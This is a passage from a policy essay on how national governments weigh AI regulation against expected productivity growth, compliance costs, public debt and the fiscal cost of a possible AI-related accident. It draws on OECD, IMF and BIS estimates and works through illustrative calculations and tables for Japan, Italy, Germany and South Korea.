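The pressure explanation cannot account for this turn. The governments involved include Japan, which has the heaviest debt of the twelve, and Australia, which owes much less than most rich countries, and their populations and budgets did not change together in 2026. The turn does not strictly contradict the explanation, which mainly concerns deployment rules.

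Competition between countries gave these governments a reason to keep AI rules light, California's most of all because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. But in the simple game between two governments, light rules stop being worthwhile once the harm at home outweighs the activity they attract, and the incidents gave every government reason to raise its estimate of that harm at the same time. A country that regulates foreign models by where companies sell them, as Australia plans to do, has little activity to lose. The competition explanation, revised in this way, can predict that many states will tighten their rules together, but only after an outside shock.

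Australia also presents strict rules as a way to compete. Its government says its planned safety duties should build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). That may be true if customers are nervous about AI, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports growing global unease after hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. But any government announcing new duties would probably make the same claim.

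Shared alarm about AI fits the timing better than ageing or rivalry does. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether frightening news leads to regulation by combining a large database of news articles with Google search data and a list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Media coverage of AI tended to rise along with regulation, but any coverage, alarming or not, might have the same effect. New AI capabilities also drive coverage, so governments may be responding to the capabilities themselves.

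Frontier safety rules would also put little burden on the economies of most governments now proposing them. If Australia, Japan and Britain adopted such rules, most of the cost would fall on American companies, whereas stricter deployment rules would burden their own hospitals and employers. This helps to explain why the alarm has led to little tightening of deployment rules. The explanation does not apply to California, where legislators regulated companies in their own state a year before the break-ins.

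Legal tradition mainly affects the form of each government's response. American states require companies to publish their plans and leave investors, journalists and courts to hold the companies to account. Japan is adding orders to a system based on guidance. Britain has relied on existing regulators and voluntary testing, and wants international principles before it writes an AI law.

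## Whether lighter AI rules would bring the growth that budgets need

A government that loosens AI rules because of ageing or debt must believe that lighter rules would raise output enough to help its budget. That belief is correct only if AI raises growth, rules are what stops firms from using it, and the treasury gets a good share of the gain. A government could act on a mistaken belief, but if lighter rules brought little growth, an ageing country would give up protection for almost no benefit.

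### How much growth AI may bring

The most detailed estimates for Japan, Italy and Germany come from economists at the OECD. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimated each industry's gain over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed × rise in adoption

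They set the gain per task at 30 per cent, the average of the three most precise experiments with workers who used AI. A task counts as exposed if AI makes it much faster to do. In finance and information services, 50 to 80 per cent of tasks are exposed, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. Adoption means using AI in a firm's core work, not just for occasional emails. They assumed that AI would spread as fast as electricity did, as computers and the internet did, or as mobile phones did.

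For example, suppose AI can speed up 40 per cent of a country's tasks and adoption rises by 30 percentage points. Productivity then rises by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 3.6 per cent over the decade, or about 0.36 points a year. Firms usually invest more when they become more productive, so the economists multiply the result by 1.5 to get an extra 0.54 points a year in output per worker.

Their estimate for Japan and Italy is 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year, depending on the pace of adoption, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 for the United States and Britain. The five industries most exposed to AI make up about 15 per cent of the economy in Japan, Italy and Germany, but a quarter in the United States. Germany should gain more than Italy or Japan because its firms are adopting AI faster.

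A newer paper, *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), adds trade between 76 economies and measures real income per head. If AI spreads as computers did, OECD countries gain between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year. South Korea is near the top of that range because its digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation favour adoption. A country that did not adopt AI would still benefit from cheaper imports, but its exporters would lose sales to more productive rivals. This supports the fear of falling behind, at least for countries that sell services such as finance and software.

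These estimates could be too low, because they assume language models as capable as those of 2023, with at most some extra software. Models have improved a lot since then. The estimates also leave out robots, which matter to Japan, South Korea and Germany. They could also be too high, because they leave out losses from misuse, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, and because gains measured in experiments may shrink in ordinary offices. The economists also warn against adding their figures to existing growth forecasts. Those forecasts already assume some technical progress, so a treasury that did this would count part of the gain twice.

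The IMF's figures for Asia are similar. In *Asia's New Growth Challenge*, Srinivasan (2026) expects shrinking populations to take about 0.3 points a year off the continent's growth by 2050, and AI and related technologies to add 0.2 to 1 point. In March the fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had put the gain at up to 0.8 points. In October she said that AI could add half a point to one point in the ageing economies of advanced Asia, which would "more than offset the demographic pressure", according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026).

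That may be too hopeful for Japan and South Korea. The fund also expects countries such as these to lose nearly a quarter of their working population by 2050, or about 1.2 per cent a year. If labour accounts for two-thirds of production, the loss takes roughly 0.8 points a year off growth, so AI would about cancel it. The figure of 0.3 points is an average that includes Asia's young countries. Cancelling the loss would still greatly help both treasuries, but they would have only the growth of a stable workforce, and more pensioners to support.

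AI may also save the least labour where an ageing country needs it most. Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), finds that AI and robots most readily replace workers in industries with young staff, such as finance. Farming and health employ many people and have older workforces, but offer less scope for automation. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, an OECD paper, also finds that exposure to automation falls quickly with age. The pressure explanation predicts exemptions from AI rules for sectors such as nursing and farming, but these would therefore release fewer workers than exempting banks, although software could still take over much of a nurse's paperwork.

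Demand could also limit growth. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that very large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market from which AI firms hope to earn their returns. That would be a much bigger transformation than the OECD estimates describe.

So far, the gains from AI are hard to see in companies' results. In a European Central Bank survey of the euro area, 44 per cent of employed people used AI at least weekly (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026). But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in Germany, the United States, Britain and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. Executives who used AI averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Britain's public Economic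 and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs funded the survey.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 points a year. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) puts the median of published estimates also at about 0.5 points. But the executives expected output, which budgets depend on, to rise by only 0.8 per cent, because they also planned to employ fewer people. In a country short of workers, the people these firms no longer need should find other jobs, and output should rise by more.

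### What keeps firms from using AI

In early 2022 the OECD surveyed more than 2,000 employers in finance and manufacturing in Germany and six other countries, in a programme that the German labour ministry helped to fund. Pearson (2025) presents the answers on four barriers to AI. Employers cited high costs most often (55 per cent), followed by a lack of skills (42 per cent), doubts about the technology (32 per cent) and government regulation (22 per cent).

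The question was whether each of these had "ever been a barrier", so 22 per cent is a generous count that includes firms a rule briefly delayed as well as firms that gave up. But the survey predates both ChatGPT and the EU AI Act, and firms may worry more about regulation now.

In newer surveys, small firms still mostly report obstacles other than regulation. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), an OECD survey of over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, highlights lack of time, maintenance costs and skills gaps, though its sample is not representative. In another survey that the OECD cites, half of the small firms that did not use generative AI said they lacked the skills.

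Regulation appears more important in surveys by industry bodies. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, regularly finds legal uncertainty near the top of companies' complaints. Its members fund it, and it campaigns for lighter rules. South Korea's Startup Alliance, whose survey found almost no start-up ready for the AI Basic Act, also represents firms that wanted more time. Firms have some reason to complain when their own lobby asks them about regulation, but that does not make their answers false, since a company lawyer's caution can stop a project whether or not the law requires it.

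Firms in different countries use AI to different degrees even under the same law. Filippucci and colleagues' G7 paper projects that 30 to 60 per cent of German firms will use AI in their core work by 2034, but only 15 to 50 per cent of Italian firms. The projection mostly extends a gap that existed before the main duties of the EU AI Act were due, so something other than the Act must have caused the gap. Japanese companies and individuals used generative AI much less than German ones when Japan had no binding AI rules. Japan's advisers blamed part of this on firms' extreme caution about compliance, but Japan had few rules to remove.

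Large firms use AI at more than twice the rate of firms overall, according to an OECD report summarised by Gibson (2026) in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*. Large firms face the same AI rules as small ones and attract more attention from regulators, so strict rules are unlikely to be the main reason that small firms lag. Compliance is still a bigger burden for small firms, because a risk assessment costs about the same whether ten people or ten thousand will use the system.

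Labour laws may matter more for growth than AI rules. Filippucci and colleagues (2026) note that Europe gained less than the United States from computers and the internet, and cite research suggesting that strict labour laws made it harder for European firms to reorganise. If the same happens with AI, relaxing the rules on AI hiring software will do little for a company that cannot change its employees' jobs.

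Firms also hesitate when they don't know what the rules will be. Aldasoro and colleagues report that many are still waiting and experimenting, uncertain about regulation, costs, reorganisation and the reliability of AI. Delaying the rules can prolong that uncertainty. A German supplier of credit-scoring software now has until December 2027 to comply, but it must still design for unfinished technical standards. Clear guidance from a well-staffed regulator would help it more than a later deadline, without reducing anyone's protection.

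### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together that is 5 to 9 per cent of the price. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A hospital that saved €50,000 a year with the system would keep at least five-sixths of the saving after paying for oversight.

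The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much higher estimate the same year, putting the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's estimate, replied that the highest costs applied only to high-risk systems whose makers did not already follow any of the required practices. Both sides had an interest in the answer, because the Center's parent organisation receives money from technology companies and the Commission was defending its own proposal. Both estimates also came before firms began building products on general-purpose models, a practice that makes it harder for a supplier to document how its system works.

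The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, is the closest precedent with measured effects. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel reported in 2022 that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones launched. Demirer and co-authors compared European and American customers of a cloud-computing company and found that the Europeans stored about 26 per cent less data two years after the law took effect. They calculated that it had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent.

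These effects are large, and they are evidence that digital rules have economic costs, but they concern activities that depend heavily on data. Neither study measured productivity across the economy, where data are a small part of most firms' costs. The GDPR covers nearly every organisation that holds personal data, whereas the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk.

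The AI Act's narrower reach allows a rough estimate of what lighter rules could add to growth. Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, a tenth of this comes from high-risk uses, and strict duties prevent half of those uses. Removing the duties would then add 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 points a year. Suppose instead that Japan's advisers are right about caution, and that legal worries hold back a fifth of all AI use, including uses the law does not cover. Removing those worries would add 0.1 points. If AI's total effect on growth is three times as large, both figures triple.

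Delaying AI rules adds less growth than repealing them, because it brings forward the use of some systems by at most the length of the delay. For the EU's duties on hiring and credit, that is 16 months, after which the duties apply. By contrast, Srinivasan said in October that reforms to raise skills and productivity could bring AI adoption forward by a decade or more. In *Shaping Asia's Future* (2026), Georgieva advised removing undue regulatory barriers and also putting suitable guardrails on AI.

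### What faster growth is worth to a treasury

"Stronger potential growth would help address the fiscal problem", Georgieva said, according to Nukta's *IMF's Georgieva warns global growth remains vulnerable despite stronger 2026 outlook*. In the debt equation, an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth lowers the debt ratio by 0.3 per cent of its level each year, so the reduction is larger where debt is higher. On the IMF's 2026 ratios, it helps Japan and Italy most.

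Extra tax revenue adds to this and matters more over time. GDP is 0.3 per cent higher in the first year, 0.6 per cent in the second and 3 per cent in the tenth. The extra output over the ten years totals 16.5 per cent of one year's GDP. Taxes and social contributions take roughly 43 per cent of GDP in Italy, 38 in Germany, 34 in Japan and 28 in South Korea. Italy would therefore collect extra revenue of about 7 per cent of one year's GDP over the decade.

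This assumes that the government taxes the new income as heavily as the old. Suppose GDP is 100, with wages of 60 and profits of 40, and the state takes 45 per cent of wages, including social contributions, and 25 per cent of profits, so it collects 37. If GDP rises to 103 and wages and profits grow at the same rate, revenue rises by 1.11. If the whole gain goes to profits, revenue rises by only 0.75, about a third less. If wages fall to 58 while profits rise to 45, revenue rises by only 0.35. With GDP still at 103, revenue does not rise at all if wages fall to about 56.

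| Effect of 0.3 points of extra growth (% of GDP) | Japan | Italy | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in debt ratio in the first year, from growth alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fall after ten years, from growth alone | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra revenue over ten years, if wages and profits grow alike | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Extra revenue over ten years, if profits take the whole gain | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
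| Total fall after ten years, if profits take the whole gain | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Heavily indebted countries have less of an advantage when extra revenue is included. Japan gains nearly four times as much as South Korea from growth alone, but only about twice as much after ten years of extra revenue. Italy gains almost as much as Japan because it taxes more.

It is too early to say how far AI will move income from wages to profits. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on its 2026 surveys in 14 countries, finds that few firms give AI a major role in staff cuts. A shortage of workers should also support wages. But Development Asia's *Asia's Graying Workforce* warns that automation could reduce the number of people paying into pension schemes, which governments would then have to top up from other taxes.

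Two things could make the gain smaller than the table shows. First, the table assumes that governments save all the extra revenue, but public employees will want raises when private pay goes up. Germany also links pensions to wages, so part of any gain there would go to pensioners. Second, the AI boom could raise interest rates. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, bond sales by AI firms rose from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025. If such borrowing eventually raised the average rate on public debt by 0.3 points, it would cancel the benefit of 0.3 points of extra growth in the debt equation, leaving only the extra revenue. Countries slow to adopt AI would pay the higher rate without getting the growth.

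AI as a whole could plausibly add 0.3 points to annual growth in Italy or Japan, whereas lighter rules might add 0.025 to 0.1 points. On the table's assumptions, lighter rules would lower the debt ratio after ten years by 0.8 to 3.3 points in Japan and 0.7 to 3 points in Italy. Japan's ratio would still be around 200 per cent, and its treasury would collect at most an extra 0.3 per cent of GDP in the tenth year. The OECD's proposed rise in Japan's consumption tax would bring in about 3 per cent of GDP a year.

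### Setting the gain against an accident

Lighter rules may also make a costly accident more likely. Suppose again that an accident forces a government to borrow 10 per cent of GDP and raises its interest rate by one percentage point. If the higher rate spreads gradually to the whole debt over the next ten years, it applies to half the debt on average. In Japan, that would add about 11 per cent of GDP in interest, bringing the total cost to about 21 per cent.

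The break-even risk is the gain from lighter rules divided by the cost of the accident. If lighter rules raise the chance of such an accident over ten years by more than this, the treasury should expect to lose money.

| | Japan | Italy | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after ten years if lighter rules add 0.025 points (% of GDP) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gain after ten years if lighter rules add 0.1 points (% of GDP) | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
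| Cost of the accident (% of GDP) | 21 | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Break-even risk, smaller gain | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Break-even risk, larger gain | 16% | 17% | 15% | 12% |

Nobody knows how large or likely such an accident would be, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that they are similar. Heavy debt raises the value of growth and the cost of an accident by similar proportions. On these assumptions, a treasury in Tokyo or Rome has hardly more reason to risk lighter rules than one in Berlin or Seoul. The result would change if a government cared much more about the next few years than about the decade as a whole, because the small gain is fairly certain and the accident may never happen.

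The calculation also does not distinguish between kinds of AI rules. Loosening the rules on deployment would bring nearly all of the growth, because the growth would come from employers, banks and hospitals using more AI. Looser deployment rules would seldom cause an accident on this scale, so a finance ministry that looked only at its own accounts would favour them even if they harmed individuals. Power grids and hospital networks are exceptions, because a failure of AI deployed there could be a national emergency.

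Loosening frontier safety rules would bring these four countries almost no growth. The OECD estimates depend on firms using abilities that models had by 2023, so a few weeks of extra testing before a new model's release would barely affect them. A developer withdrawing from the market would do more damage. Stricter supervision is also cheap. South Korea's planned spending on AI safety and trust in 2027 is about a thousandth of 1 per cent of GDP. Spending ten times as much every year for a decade would cost about 0.1 per cent of GDP in total, and would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the accident described here by one percentage point.
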